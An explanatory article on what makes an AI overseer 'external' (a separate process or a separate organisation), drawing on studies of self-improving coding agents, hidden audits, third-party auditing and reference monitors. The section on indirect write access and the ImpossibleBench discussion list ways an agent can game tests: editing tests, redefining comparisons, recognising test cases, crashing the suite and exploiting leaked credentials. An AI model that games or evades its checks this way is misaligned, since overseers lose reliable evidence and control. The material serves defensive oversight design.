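# What "external" means for an AI overseer: a separate process or a separate organisation

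## Two meanings of an external overseer

In AI safety, an external overseer is a check on an AI system that sits outside that system. The idea applies to anything that optimises, because an optimiser searches for changes that raise its score, and making the test easier is one such change. Researchers and policy writers therefore commonly require that the system be unable to reach the check. They do not all mean the same thing by this, and a safeguard that meets one meaning can do almost nothing to meet another. Engineers who build self-improving software usually mean a separate program that the AI system cannot alter. People who write about audit and regulation usually mean a separate institution with its own management and money.

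### A coding agent and its tests

Suppose a company runs a coding agent, which is a language model that can read files, write code and execute it. The company has the agent repeatedly rewrite a program that plans routes for delivery vans, mostly at night with nobody watching. After each rewrite, a test suite runs the new version on a few hundred routing problems and scores it. If the new version reaches the pass mark and does no worse than its predecessor, it replaces the predecessor. Otherwise, it is discarded and the agent tries again.

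The agent is the *optimiser*, which is whatever searches for changes that raise a score. A training process is also an optimiser, and so is a company pursuing a sales target. The test suite is the *overseer*, the component, person or body that judges the optimiser's output and can accept it, reject it or stop it. The *gate* is the step where the overseer accepts or rejects a new version. An *invariant* is a condition that must stay true whatever the optimiser changes. Here it might be "never deploy a version that scores below 95", which is supposed to hold even if the agent rewrites every line of the routing program.

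*Write access* is the ability to change a file, parameter, setting or record. The agent needs write access to the routing program to do its job. Whether it can also write to the folder with the tests may depend on how somebody set up the directories. *Shared state* is anything that both the optimiser and the overseer depend on, such as memory, model weights, training data or tools. If the agent and the test suite both take their travel times from one table, a mistake in the table makes both wrong.

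*Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (Guo, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop like this. Language models spent ten rounds rewriting programs that play Atari games. In each round, the model edited two files, one with the game-playing policy and one with the tests for it. The accepted state at the start of round *t* is a pair, $x_t = (\pi_t, T_t)$, of policy and tests, so the optimiser edits the measuring instrument along with the policy.

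*Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026) describes a different loop, in which the agent starts a fresh session at every iteration and remembers only what it saved in git, a version-control system. After the run, a separate scorer grades the program saved at each iteration on held-out data, which the experimenters keep from the agent. Because the run is already over, the scorer measures the agent's work but can't block any of it. To check for one kind of shared state, the experimenters also used three scripts that scan the agent's starting files for leaked answers, such as identifiers from the held-out data, tuned parameter values, or suspiciously precise numbers from the answer key.

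### Apart from the agent, or apart from the company

On the process reading, the test suite is external if it shares no state with the agent and the agent has no write access to it. This holds even if the company writes the tests, pays for the server and looks at the scores every day.

*Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026), which takes its definitions from earlier work by Zhou and colleagues, treats a self-improving system after *k* rounds as a bundle of four parts, $S_k = (\Theta_k, H_k, \Phi_k, D_k)$. Θ is the model, H is the software harness around it, Φ is the improvement procedure, and D is the store of past experience and feedback. Φ includes a verification stage, and because Φ is one of its own inputs, a round of improvement can change Φ, including that stage. The independent evaluator is outside the bundle. It is a set of tasks with a scoring criterion that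 Φ "cannot read, train on, or modify".

The words "read" and "train on" make the requirement stricter than a ban on editing. An agent that can read the routing tests can cheat without editing them, by writing a program that recognises those few hundred problems and returns stored answers. A test file that the agent reads and the suite runs is therefore shared state, even if the agent cannot change it. For this reason, Guo and colleagues prevent the agent from reading or writing their protective audit. After each attempt, the agent learns only "accept" or "reject".

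Others who build agents also tend to favour this meaning. Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, run their evaluator as a separately scheduled process. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026), a runtime for AI agents from researchers at Amazon, keeps each agent's permissions in a record that the agent never writes.

If "external" means a separate organisation, the same test suite is external only if a body with different management, budget and interests runs it. Sealing the server does not make the suite external, however well the company does it. Giving the suite to the company's own safety team doesn't either, because the executives who want the launch also set that team's budget.

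*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) is the clearest example. It calls for third parties to verify what the developers of the most capable AI systems claim about safety and security, and to evaluate those developers' systems and practices against relevant standards. Otherwise, it argues, companies end up "grading their own homework". A developer pushes for capability, speed and market position while also judging whether its own system is too risky to release, and the paper describes internal pressure on safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early.

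They do not think being a separate organisation is enough, though. Their definition of an audit also requires deep, secure access to non-public information, which is a condition on the auditor's evidence rather than the auditor's employer. Sawaf (2026), in *The Incoherence of Reflexive AI Governance*, goes furthest in this direction and would not let the operator of an AI system produce, host or maintain that system's governance layer.

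### A sealed test and a poorly informed auditor

Suppose the routing tests run on a separate server. The agent has no credentials for the server, shares no data with it, never sees the problems, and learns only whether each version was accepted. The tests are then fully external in the sense of being a separate process. Now suppose the launch is on Friday, no version has passed since Monday, and the head of product asks an engineer to lower the pass mark from 95 to 90. The engineer can do this in a minute, and nobody outside the company has to know. The invariant would then have changed even though the agent had not tampered with anything.

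The same gap exists in the audit that Guo and colleagues propose. The harness, the software that runs the loop, fixes the hidden test cases and the margin by which a new version may fall short of the old one. The agent cannot change either, but whoever runs the harness can. The design still meets their stated requirement that at least one acceptance signal be outside the *agent's* control, and they do not claim that it restrains the agent's owner.

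The opposite case is an outside auditor with bad evidence. The auditing firm has its own directors and no stake in the delivery business, so it is external in the sense of being a separate organisation. Once a month the company sends it score charts, a summary of recent changes and a sample of logs. But the agent wrote the summary, the program under test produced the logs, and the company picked the sample. The auditor therefore has very little evidence for checking whether the agent's summaries are too rosy.

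Real reviews are better than the monthly folder, but they also depend partly on the developer. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, examined the AI developer Anthropic's argument that the risk of sabotage by its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models was very low but not negligible. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts. METR then followed up on the arguments and obtained further non-public evidence, in writing and in conversation.

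METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concerns Anthropic's risk report of February 2026. Anthropic gave METR its own internal review of the report, some results of its internal monitoring for signs that AI was speeding up its research, and the questions from an internal survey on model use. METR could press for more and did so in the earlier review. Still, a reviewer who reads some of a company's monitoring results depends on the company to collect them properly and pass on the ones that matter.

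Brundage and colleagues define four assurance levels that reflect this dependence. At the lower levels, auditors rely more on what the company tells them, and only at the highest can they rule out materially significant deception by the company. They place the best current practice at level one and say that levels three and four are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. By their account, then, outside auditors of AI companies still rely heavily on what those companies tell them.

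Much of the disagreement disappears once people specify which optimiser they are worried about. If it is the agent, the sealed server is a serious obstacle, whoever owns it. If it is the company, which is trying to meet a launch date, the server belongs to the optimiser. When the engineer spends a minute changing the pass mark, the optimiser is then using write access to its own overseer, which is exactly what process separation forbids.

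### Oversight and control

The word "oversight" is also ambiguous. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) found people using it interchangeably with "control" and proposed separating the two. In their definition, control is operational, happens before or during deployment, and aims to prevent failures. Oversight happens afterwards, or at the level of policy and governance, and works through detection, repair and incentives. They allow for preventative oversight, such as red-teaming, in which people attack a system before release to find its weak points, but they add that finding a weak point prevents nothing unless some control follows.

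Whether a check counts as control or oversight depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. The paper's example is an automated production line with a human inspector at the end. The inspector rejects the same items wherever the boundary is drawn, but is an overseer if the system is only the line and part of the system's control if the system includes the inspector.

The same is true of the routing program. If the system is the agent alone, the test suite oversees it by inspecting finished versions and rejecting some. If the system includes the suite, the suite is a control that the company built in before any version reached a van. Manheim and Homewood regard where to draw the boundary as a management decision, but not a purely verbal one, because it can affect how people run the system. They ask developers to document which method of supervision they are using and what it is for.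 They also want that documentation to be public or open to outside review, since otherwise a reader cannot tell a real safeguard from "safety-washing".

The term "overseer", as defined above, covers both sides of their distinction, but it requires the power to accept, reject or stop. An auditor who can only publish an opinion does not have that power unless somebody who can halt a deployment has agreed to act on the opinion.

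### Three practical questions

Answering three narrower questions often makes it easier to decide whether an overseer is external. Can the optimiser edit the overseer, directly or through something the overseer depends on? Do the overseer's data come from the environment or from the optimiser's reports? Who, other than the optimiser, must give recorded permission before anyone changes an invariant?

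These tests come from several literatures. Park and Choi nearly combine the questions about editing and data by requiring that the agent cannot write to the values their evaluator reads and that an independent process produces those values. The question about permission is closer to separation of duties, a rule that Eisenach and colleagues apply to agents, under which whoever can author an effect may not also authorise it. Writers on audit reach a similar conclusion by reasoning about conflicts of interest, without mentioning software.

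The sealed server does well on editing, as long as the agent is the optimiser. It does fairly well on data, since the suite runs each version itself and doesn't use anything the agent writes about it. However, the suite's few hundred stored problems differ from the conditions vans meet in traffic. The server does badly on permission, because one engineer can lower the pass mark on request.

The agent cannot directly alter the staff of the auditor who receives the monthly folder, but it can influence them indirectly because it writes part of what they read. Their data also come largely from the optimiser. Whether the company needs the auditor's permission to make changes depends on the contract. If the contract forbids lowering the pass mark without the auditor's signature, the auditor can block the change that the engineer made in a minute, despite being badly informed.

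## What happens when an optimiser writes its own tests

Suppose the delivery company takes its test suite off the sealed server and lets the coding agent edit the tests along with the routing program. It might do this because a program that changes every night needs new tests and nobody else is working at that hour. Under the same invariant, a new version still needs to score 95 to replace the old one. But the agent can now raise the score either by finding better routes or by changing what the suite measures, and the company can't tell which from the score alone.

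When the test suite $T$ is fixed, the agent searches for a program $\pi$ that makes the score $S(\pi, T)$ high. If it can also edit $T$, it searches over $\pi$ and $T$ together, and the easiest way to get a high score is to write a suite with one test that every program passes. Much less extreme changes to $T$ can also make the score a poor measure of the program.

### Easier tests without any cheating

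Say the program solves 270 of the 300 stored problems, which is a score of 90. The agent changes the code for one-way streets and adds 300 new tests with only five stops each, because it can reliably work out the answers to small problems. The program solves all the new tests. Its score rises to 95, with 570 out of 600 solved, and it passes, even though the vans' routes may not have improved at all.

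The agent can also loosen a threshold. If a test fails whenever a route is more than 2% longer than the best known one, and this happens only on some nights, raising the limit to 5% looks like a reasonable fix. Human engineers do this too, and they are sometimes right to.

Mistakes shared by the program and its tests are harder to spot. If the agent allows no time for unloading in either the program or the tests, every test passes but the vans run late.

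In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) measured how often language models catch faults in their own programs. They had five models write programs for standard coding tasks and kept only the faulty ones, leaving out programs so broken that most reference tests caught them. They then asked the model that wrote each program to write tests for it. A test counted as catching the fault only if it failed on the faulty program and passed on a correct one. The models caught about 14% of the faults when they wrote the tests in the same conversation as the faulty code, and 25% when they started a fresh session and saw only the task description.

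Asking the models to reason step by step or double-check their tests did not close the gap, and neither did writing more tests. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 7,789 tests when it saw the code and had to verify its own work, and 4,374 when it saw only the description, but the smaller set caught more faults. Konstantinou and colleagues suspect that the expected outputs are the problem. A test can trigger the faulty behaviour and still miss the fault if it lists the wrong output as correct.

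*Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) found the same thing with real bugs from open-source Java projects, where each buggy method is paired with its repaired version. One buggy method compares text and wrongly treats "abc" as different from "abc" when the two are stored as different types of object. A model that saw this code wrote a test requiring the wrong answer. Across all the models, 3.84% of the tests written from buggy code required the buggy behaviour, and 2.98% would catch the bug. For tests written from the repaired code, the figures were 0.46% and 8.51%.

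Better models may not fix this. In the same study, the models that wrote the most bug-catching tests from good code also wrote the most bug-asserting tests from bad code, with a correlation of 0.90. This is partly because some models write more tests than others, but the correlation between the percentages was still 0.72. Hiding the code and giving the model only its own description of what the code was meant to do raised bug-catching tests to 4.50%, still far below what the models managed when shown correct code.

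A loop that keeps whatever scores well will keep an easier test for the same reason it keeps a better route, even if the agent doesn't want to cheat. Agents sometimes defeat a check more directly. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a self-modifying coding agent that earned a perfect score on a check of its own behaviour by disabling part of what the check relied on, without fixing the fault.

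### Ten rounds of Atari

The experiment by Guo and colleagues shows what these small effects add up to. Agents spend ten rounds editing both a game-playing policy and its tests, starting from a weak policy and an initial set of tests that the agent wrote. After every round, the experimenters record two scores. The *self-score* is the policy's result on the agent's own tests, with a maximum of 1.00. The *deployment score* is the policy's average score in the real game over 30 complete episodes that the agent never sees.

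The hidden episodes also differ a little from the game the agent practises on. For example, the game in these episodes sometimes repeats the previous action whatever the policy chooses. This is a fair imitation of deployment, where conditions rarely match those in testing exactly. But some of the gap between the two scores comes from this change in conditions and would exist even with honest, careful tests.

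Seven models each played five games, and all 35 combinations ended with a self-score of at least 0.70. In deployment, fifteen of them scored below random play, and six of those got the lowest possible score in Pong, losing 21–0. A gate that accepted every self-score of 0.70 or more would have let all fifteen of these policies through.

Guo and colleagues distinguish two ways an agent can end up with a poor policy that passes its own tests. Sometimes the agent never finds a useful policy. In other runs it finds one but loses it through later edits, while the tests change to fit the new policy's mistakes. In one run on Breakout, a game in which a paddle bounces a ball at a wall of bricks, DeepSeek-V4-Flash reached 17.6 points, dropped to 7.5, climbed back to 18.1 and finished at 12.2. The pass rate on its own tests stayed near 1.00 throughout. For a system that is meant to improve continually,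 losing a good policy is probably the more worrying failure, because the agent had already done the hard work of finding one.

All of these scores are low for Breakout. The setup is based on *Learning Beyond Gradients* (Weng, 2026), in which a coding agent that could see the real game score and watch replays improved from 387 points to 507, 839 and finally 864, the maximum. The two sets of runs differ in too many ways to compare directly, but Weng's results make it hard to argue that coding agents can't write a good Breakout policy.

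### The hidden audit, step by step

Guo and colleagues propose a remedy called SEAL, for Sealed Exogenous Acceptance Loop, where "exogenous" means from outside the agent. The agent can still use its own tests for debugging, but they no longer determine what the loop keeps.

A round begins with the accepted pair of policy and tests, $(\pi_t, T_t)$. The agent edits both files and submits a candidate pair, $(\pi', T')$. The harness then plays both policies, old and new, on a fixed set of hidden cases and gets an audit score $A$ for each. It accepts the candidate if

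$$A(\pi') \geq A(\pi_t) - \delta,$$

where $\delta$ is a small margin that the harness also fixes. With a margin of 1 and an old policy at 14, a candidate with 13.2 gets in and a candidate with 8 does not. The margin is there because two runs of equally good policies rarely give exactly the same score. If the candidate fails, the harness restores the old policy and the old tests together, and the next round starts from there.

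Restoring both files matters because the agent would otherwise keep tests it had just adapted to a policy the audit rejected. The other three conditions are the same as for the sealed routing tests: the agent cannot write to the audit, cannot read it, and learns only the verdict.

To find out which parts of SEAL matter, Guo and colleagues compared it with several weaker arrangements. One had no protection. A "monotone" rule checked that the agent had not visibly weakened its tests, and a "discriminative" rule checked that the new policy beat a trivial baseline. An "endogenous" gate could reject candidates but had no hidden audit. A "leaky" version used the same audit as SEAL but gave the agent the numerical audit scores after a rejection.

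### What the audit changed

On Breakout, GPT-5.5 had a perfect self-score of 1.00 without protection, but its deployment score was 7.4. With the hidden audit, its deployment score was 15.2, and Gemini-3-Flash's increased from 7.9 to 30.0. The audit raised the average for all six models in this comparison.

The rules about the agent's own tests did much worse. The monotone and discriminative rules each left four of the six models scoring lower than they had with no protection. An agent can obey the monotone rule by adding ever harder tests of a situation that rarely comes up. It can obey the discriminative rule by beating a policy that barely moves, even if it has just lost half of what the previous version could do. Neither rule compares the new policy with the old one under realistic conditions. Final self-scores stayed between 0.78 and 1.00 across all the arrangements, so someone watching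 only that number could hardly have told which arrangement was running.

Each average comes from only three repetitions with different random seeds, and the ranges are wide. GPT-5.5 with the hidden audit scored 15.2 in the main comparison and 22.0 in a smaller pilot. The spread is easiest to see in the game Ms. Pac-Man, where Gemini-3-Flash averaged 1,572 points without protection and 1,713 with the audit. The half-range (half the distance between the best and worst run) was 1,652 without protection and 763 with the audit, so the 141-point difference is almost no evidence that the audit raised the score. DeepSeek-V4-Flash went from 204 (half-range 140) to 1,092 (half-range 213) on the same game, which is much harder to attribute to luck.

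Four models were each tested on Ms. Pac-Man, Pong and Space Invaders, with and without the audit. Results were better with the audit in nine of the twelve comparisons, tied in two and slightly worse in one. Both ties were in Pong, where two models lost every point with or without the audit. An audit can stop an agent from discarding a good policy, but it can't help when the agent never found one.

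The main Breakout comparison also did not give every arrangement the same number of attempts, so some of the gain might have come from extra searching, as Guo and colleagues point out. The pilot fixed this by allowing the same number of candidates in each case.

| Model | No protection | Endogenous gate | Hidden audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 12.2 | 16.4 | 16.2 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 9.9 | 17.6 | 20.8 |
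| MiniMax-M2.7 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7.5 | 19.9 | 22.0 |
| Average | 7.7 | 13.9 | 15.4 |

*Final deployment scores on Breakout with equal numbers of candidates.*

The audit still performs best on average, but the endogenous gate (middle column) does surprisingly well. It recovers about four fifths of the improvement, and for DeepSeek-V4-Flash it does marginally better than the audit. All three arrangements reached similar peaks, but without protection the agents lost an average of 6.9 points between their best version and their last, compared with 0.5 with the endogenous gate and 0.4 with the hidden audit. On this evidence, much of the benefit comes from being able to reject a candidate and keep the old version. The hidden audit adds some further benefit, but four models on one game are not enough to say how much.

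Keeping the audit scores secret seems to matter. Five of the six models did worse when the harness revealed the scores, and one did equally well either way. Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro had the largest drop, from 35.1 to 12.7. With only three seeds per model, that drop suggests a risk but doesn't reliably measure how much secrecy helps.

The audit can also be wrong. In a longer run, the harness accepted two early versions from DeepSeek-V4-Flash and rejected all 19 that followed. The rejected versions had audit scores between 5.7 and 8.0, far below those of the two it accepted, so the rejections look sensible. But the second acceptance was a mistake. The audit score rose from 12.7 to 14.2 while the deployment score fell from 17.6 to 13.8, and the loop kept the worse version for the rest of the run. Guo and colleagues therefore say only that the audit reduces large losses. How good the final policy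 can get depends on whether the hidden cases rank policies in the same order as the real game.

The same experimenters wrote the audit, chose its margin, ran it, and tested whether it worked. The audit ran as a separate process, but not under a separate organisation. That was enough here because the agent was the only optimiser in the experiment.

### Why a cleverer reader doesn't help

Basic statistics limits how well a second model or an experienced engineer could tell, even by reading the results of self-written tests more carefully, whether a score of 0.98 reflects real performance.

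A gate can reject a better version (a false rejection) or accept a worse one (a false acceptance). Let $x$ be the evidence the gate receives, which could be a single score or a whole folder of logs. This evidence has the probability distribution $P_{\text{good}}$ for better versions and $P_{\text{bad}}$ for worse ones. The *total variation distance* between the two distributions, $d$, is the largest gap, across all sets of possible results, between how often better and worse versions produce a result in that set. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap.

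Every gate amounts to a choice of which results to accept. Call that set $A$. The false rejection rate is $1 - P_{\text{good}}(A)$, and the false acceptance rate is $P_{\text{bad}}(A)$. Add them up and rearrange:

$$1 - P_{\text{good}}(A) + P_{\text{bad}}(A) = 1 - \left[P_{\text{good}}(A) - P_{\text{bad}}(A)\right] \geq 1 - d.$$

The last step holds because the bracketed term is the gap for one particular set, and $d$ is the largest gap for any set. In their MIT lecture notes, *6.S951 Modern Mathematical Statistics Fall 2024*, Bates and Tecchio (2024) prove this and show that the best possible gate reaches the limit exactly. That gate accepts whatever results are more common among better versions.

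If $d$ is 0.2, the two error rates must add up to at least 0.8, so at least one of them is 0.4 or more. In an example adapted from Bates and Tecchio, better versions get a high test result 30% of the time, a middling one 60% and a low one 10%. For worse versions, the figures are 10%, 60% and 30%. A strict gate that accepts only high results rejects 70% of the better versions and accepts 10% of the worse ones. A lenient gate that also accepts middling results rejects 10% of the better versions and accepts 70% of the worse ones. Tossing a coin over each middling result makes both error rates 40%. The two rates add up to 0.8 in all three cases, so moving the pass mark only exchanges one kind of error for the other.

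These error rates apply to each type of version separately. The chance that a given release is bad also depends on how often the agent produces bad versions. Nobody has measured $d$ for a real coding agent's self-written tests, so 0.2 is only an illustration. An agent that edits its tests can lower $d$, because each easier test makes worse versions look more like better ones. If every version gets a self-score of 1.00, $d$ is 0, the two error rates add up to at least 1, and using the score does not improve the gate's decisions.

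The limit applies to anyone who sees only that evidence, however clever or independent they are. An outside auditor who receives only the agent's test results faces the same limit of 0.8 as the company's own engineer. Getting past it requires evidence that better separates good versions from bad ones. The hidden audit in the Atari experiment gets this evidence by running the old and new policies itself.

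### How a hidden test wears out

A hidden test is a good source of such evidence, but it becomes less reliable with use. Machine-learning competitions had this problem long before coding agents did. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) explains that entrants who submit repeatedly to a leaderboard can start to fit the hidden data without seeing it. They keep the changes that raise their score, and some of those changes raised it only by luck.

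Telling the agent only "accept" or "reject" slows overfitting and doesn't seem to hurt performance much. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) describes Claude-based research agents that trained models on eight datasets with different amounts of feedback from a validation set, which is data held back for comparing versions. Agents that got one bit of feedback at a time did as well as agents that saw full numerical scores, or better. Agents told to maximise the validation score no matter what did overfit. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, their validation result was more than 10% better than their result on data they had never been scored against.

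Still, even a yes or no reveals something about the hidden cases. Ten rounds of accept or reject can produce up to $2^{10}$, or 1,024, different histories, and what the agent tries next depends on which history it has had. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) proposes a method called REUSE, which fixes a total allowance for error over the whole run and divides it among all the possible histories, so that each decision stays statistically valid whichever history occurs. The more decisions a gate has to make, the smaller the allowance for each one and the stronger the evidence it requires.

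Luck is a problem within a single round too. *SAGE* (2026) studies agents that repeatedly edit their own instruction document. It finds that gates based on an average score accept edits that were merely lucky, as well as edits that raise the average while breaking cases the agent could already solve. It proposes a gate that compares the old and new versions item by item and accepts an edit only if the wins outnumber the losses by more than chance would explain.

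*Recursive Self-Editing* (2026) gives some idea of the size of these effects. A language model writes edits to its own weights, and the harness merges an edit only if the new model beats the old one on a hidden test, called the gate. Over five generations the gate score rose by 2.50 points, from 73.95% to 76.45%. One of the four accepted edits had gained just 0.10 points. The final model scored 1.45 points higher than the original on a separate test that played no part in the decisions. So the improvement was probably real, but it was larger on the gate, which was used to select the edits. Noise and differences between the two sets of questions could each explain some of that gap.

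### Letting agents improve the evaluator

An agent can still have some part in its own evaluation. Guo and colleagues let agents keep their own tests, and Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, go further and let the evaluators evolve along with the agents they judge. They do this because there is no ready-made benchmark for how good a newly written scientific paper is, and benchmarks for other tasks get saturated or are open to exploitation.

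The system divides the search into periods. Within each period, one frozen evaluator judges every agent while the system develops challengers. At the end of the period, the challengers and the current evaluator compete on an *anchor*, a fixed set of held-out cases with objective or human labels. For a paper reviewer, the labels are real decisions to accept or reject papers. A challenger takes over only if it does better than the current evaluator. The system then deletes every record that depended on the old evaluator, so that it never mixes scores from different evaluators.

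If each estimate of an evaluator's quality is within $\eta$ of its true score on the anchor, $Q$, the replacement satisfies

$$Q(e_{\text{new}}) \geq Q(e_{\text{old}}) - 2\eta.$$

For instance, if the estimates are accurate to within two percentage points, the replacement for an evaluator that is right 80% of the time on the anchor will be right at least 76% of the time on it. An evaluator can't win the position by scoring the agents generously, because the agents' opinion of it doesn't count.

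On DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, the best agent from this search solved 82.1% of held-out tasks, compared with 75.0% for a search with a fixed evaluator. The benchmark's own tests determined these results, so this is good evidence that an evolving evaluator can help. The evidence from paper writing is weaker. The acceptance rate rose from 21.8% to 40.5%, but the panel judging the papers also consisted of AI agents. Iacob and colleagues had already found that their reviewers could be too lenient towards machine-written work. They dealt with this by collecting generated papers that earlier reviewers had accepted and rewarding new reviewers for rejecting them.

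The agents in this system can edit the program that writes papers, the program that reviews them and even the program that proposes the edits. They cannot edit the scoring harness, and the labels in the anchor stay fixed.

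## No write access: direct and indirect ways to change an overseer

An optimiser cannot edit an overseer if nothing it is able to do would change the overseer's verdict on a given piece of work. This is stricter than being unable to open the overseer's files. Write $V(c, s)$ for the verdict on a candidate $c$, where $s$ is the state of everything else that the verdict depends on. The optimiser is free to change $c$, since producing better candidates is its job. It cannot edit the overseer if, for every sequence of actions open to it,

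$$V(c, s') = V(c, s) \quad \text{for every } c,$$

where $s'$ is the state after those actions.

Nobody can try every sequence of actions, so in practice a reviewer does a simpler check by tracing permissions. The reviewer lists everything that belongs to $s$, then records who or what can change each item, who or what can change those people or things, and so on. The condition holds if no chain of permissions leads from the optimiser to an item on the list. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) connects this kind of analysis to the old computer security question of whether somebody who lacks a right can acquire it under the system's own rules.

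The check can raise false alarms, because a chain may exist without ever affecting a verdict. Leaving an item off the list is worse, because the overseer then looks safe when it isn't.

### What a verdict depends on

If the delivery company moves its test suite back to a separate server and removes the agent's write access to the test files, the verdict will still depend on much besides those files.

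| Item | How the agent might still change it |
|---|---|
| Test code | The suite imports a distance function from the routing program's folder |
| Pass mark | The server copies its settings from the agent's repository every night |
| Credentials | The server's password appears in an old log that the agent can read |
| Scheduler | The suite runs only on changes labelled "routing", and the agent writes the labels |
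| Verdict channel | The deployment script searches a log for the word "pass", and the routing program can print to that log |

*Possible indirect routes to the delivery company's test suite.*

Most of these are conveniences that somebody could easily have added for another reason. Importing the distance function saves writing it twice, for example.

The list should also cover what happens when no verdict arrives. If the deployment script treats a missing verdict as approval, an agent that can crash the suite can get its own work approved. Eisenach and colleagues' L3M, the agent runtime described earlier, avoids this by recording an objection when the reviewer's reply contains no verdict or the software cannot reach the reviewer.

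Stored verdicts can also give an agent an indirect way to influence its overseer. *AgentBouncer* (2026) describes a system in which a language model decides whether a coding agent may access particular resources. The system stores each decision for the rest of the run, and the model can extend an "allow" to everything under a folder. This avoids a lot of repeated work, but it makes some later verdicts depend on what the agent asked for first.

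### A chain that file permissions miss

The suite has to run the routing program to test it. Suppose it loads the program into its own process, gets the length of a route from it, and checks that this is no more than 2% above the best known length. In many programming languages, a program can define what "less than" means for the objects it returns, so the routing program could return an object that counts as smaller than any number and pass every test.

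The agent has written only to the routing program, which it is allowed to do. The test files are intact and the pass mark is still 95, so someone who checked the permissions on every file would find nothing wrong. But the suite runs the routing program inside itself, and the program then changes the comparison that produces the verdict.

Language models have used this trick. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered the tests in standard coding tasks so that they contradicted the written instructions. The models were told to follow the instructions and leave the tests alone, so any program that passed had cheated. On one set of these tasks, GPT-5 cheated 54% of the time.

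Zhong and colleagues sorted the cheating into four methods: editing the tests, redefining comparisons (as above), having the program count how often the tests had called it and change its answer accordingly, and recognising a particular test and returning the answer that would pass it. Claude models and Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in more than 79% of their cheating attempts, so file permissions would have stopped most of those attempts. GPT-5 and o3 used each of the four methods more than 14% of the time, so permissions would have stopped much less of their cheating. These results show that the chain is a practical concern, but they are a poor guide to how often a current agent would cheat, because the models all date from 2025 and the rates changed a lot with the wording of the instructions.

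The delivery company can prevent this by running the routing program in a separate process. The suite would accept only a plain list of stops from the program and add up the distance itself.

### The reference monitor

Computer security has called this kind of check a *reference monitor* since 1972. The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and some of them would write and run their own programs on it. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) therefore assumes a malicious user who already has legitimate access, which is close to the position of a coding agent. The report recommends a reference monitor that compares every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program with a list of what the user is authorised to do. It sets three requirements for the mechanism that implements the monitor.

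The mechanism has to be tamper-proof. This rules out any design that lets the user alter the monitor or its list, including by the indirect routes in the table above.

The check also has to run every time. Anderson reasons that if it is suspended for some programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus and have to meet the same requirements. The delivery company may have an emergency script that sends a new version to the vans without waiting for the tests. By this reasoning, the script is part of the overseer, and if the agent can edit it, blocking the agent's access to the server achieves very little.

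Finally, the mechanism has to be "small enough to be subject to analysis and tests", and somebody must be able to show that the analysis is complete. This rules out a monitor that nobody can check, even if it may well work. Testing the monitor by attacking it is not enough because, according to the report, the security of a system is still unknown after a team of testers fails to break in.

One large commercial system of the time failed all three. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but to read or write data the program had to call the operating system, most of which ran with that restriction turned off. The operating system did not qualify as the monitor either, because it and its supporting software contained 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify, and testers had broken into it several times.

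The report acknowledges that the idea does not cover everything the monitor relies on, including user identification, locked doors, protected communications and working hardware. The compiler, which turns source code into a program the machine can run, also needs checking, because a compromised compiler can put a hidden flaw into a monitor whose source code is perfect.

People who build AI agents now use the same three requirements. *Causality Laundering* (2026) puts its monitor in a separate process and passes every tool call through it, assuming that the agent has no other way to reach the tools. That assumption takes work to satisfy. *Kairos* (2026) points out that a monitor placed where an agent issues its tool calls receives only the actions the agent declares. "Run this script" is one declared action, whatever the script does. *Kairos* therefore puts its monitor at a lower level, where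 data enter and leave the isolated environment.

According to *Tether* (2026), many agent systems in production have a second language model review commands before they run. Such a reviewer may be useful, but it does not meet the size requirement of the 1972 standard, because nobody knows how to analyse a large language model completely. *Tether* uses low-level records to work out what a command actually does, such as reading, copying or uploading, and compares this with a policy written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs.

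A proved monitor still depends on things outside the proof. *Agenra* (2026), which also has a proved core, lists several: the path by which tool calls reach the monitor, the compiler, and the completeness of the policy. The monitor cannot enforce a rule that someone forgot to write. If someone tampers with a directory where the monitor looks up addresses, the monitor can follow its rule correctly and still approve the wrong address.

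### What "read-only" covers

Engineers often label a component "read-only" to indicate that it can't change anything, but Chen and colleagues found that this isn't always true. They studied 13 configurations of three coding agents: OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI, and OpenCode. They listed 599 outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the project folder, and worked out which participants could bring about each one, alone or together. The participants were the AI assistant, the human user and, in some configurations, a second model that reviews the assistant's requests.

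Codex's reviewer has a read-only profile, yet Chen and colleagues found that it could bring about 134 of the outcomes by itself. Most were reads, but 27 changed the state of the system, for instance by altering a running session or acting through a database connection that was already open. The restriction held in the ordinary file-writing tests but did not cover everything else the reviewer could reach. A further two outcomes depended on administrator rights that the reviewer already had in those tests.

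The same gap could exist in the routing example. Giving the agent read-only access to the test folder protects only the files in that folder. If the suite loads its 300 problems into a database when it starts, and the agent can write to that database, the agent can still change the problems.

Blocking one route is not much use if another stays open. OpenCode's planning mode restricts the built-in file editor but leaves the agent a command line, and a single participant could still bring about the same 537 outcomes as in the normal mode. Gemini CLI's planning mode removes the command line, and the number of possible outcomes fell from 552 to 76. So it makes more sense to ask whether the agent can bring about an outcome, such as a lower pass mark, than whether a particular tool is switched off.

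The counts show what is possible in particular versions of these products. They don't measure how likely an outcome is or how much harm it would do. The totals are minimums, because any route that Chen and colleagues missed could only increase them.

### Keeping the criteria under a separate grant

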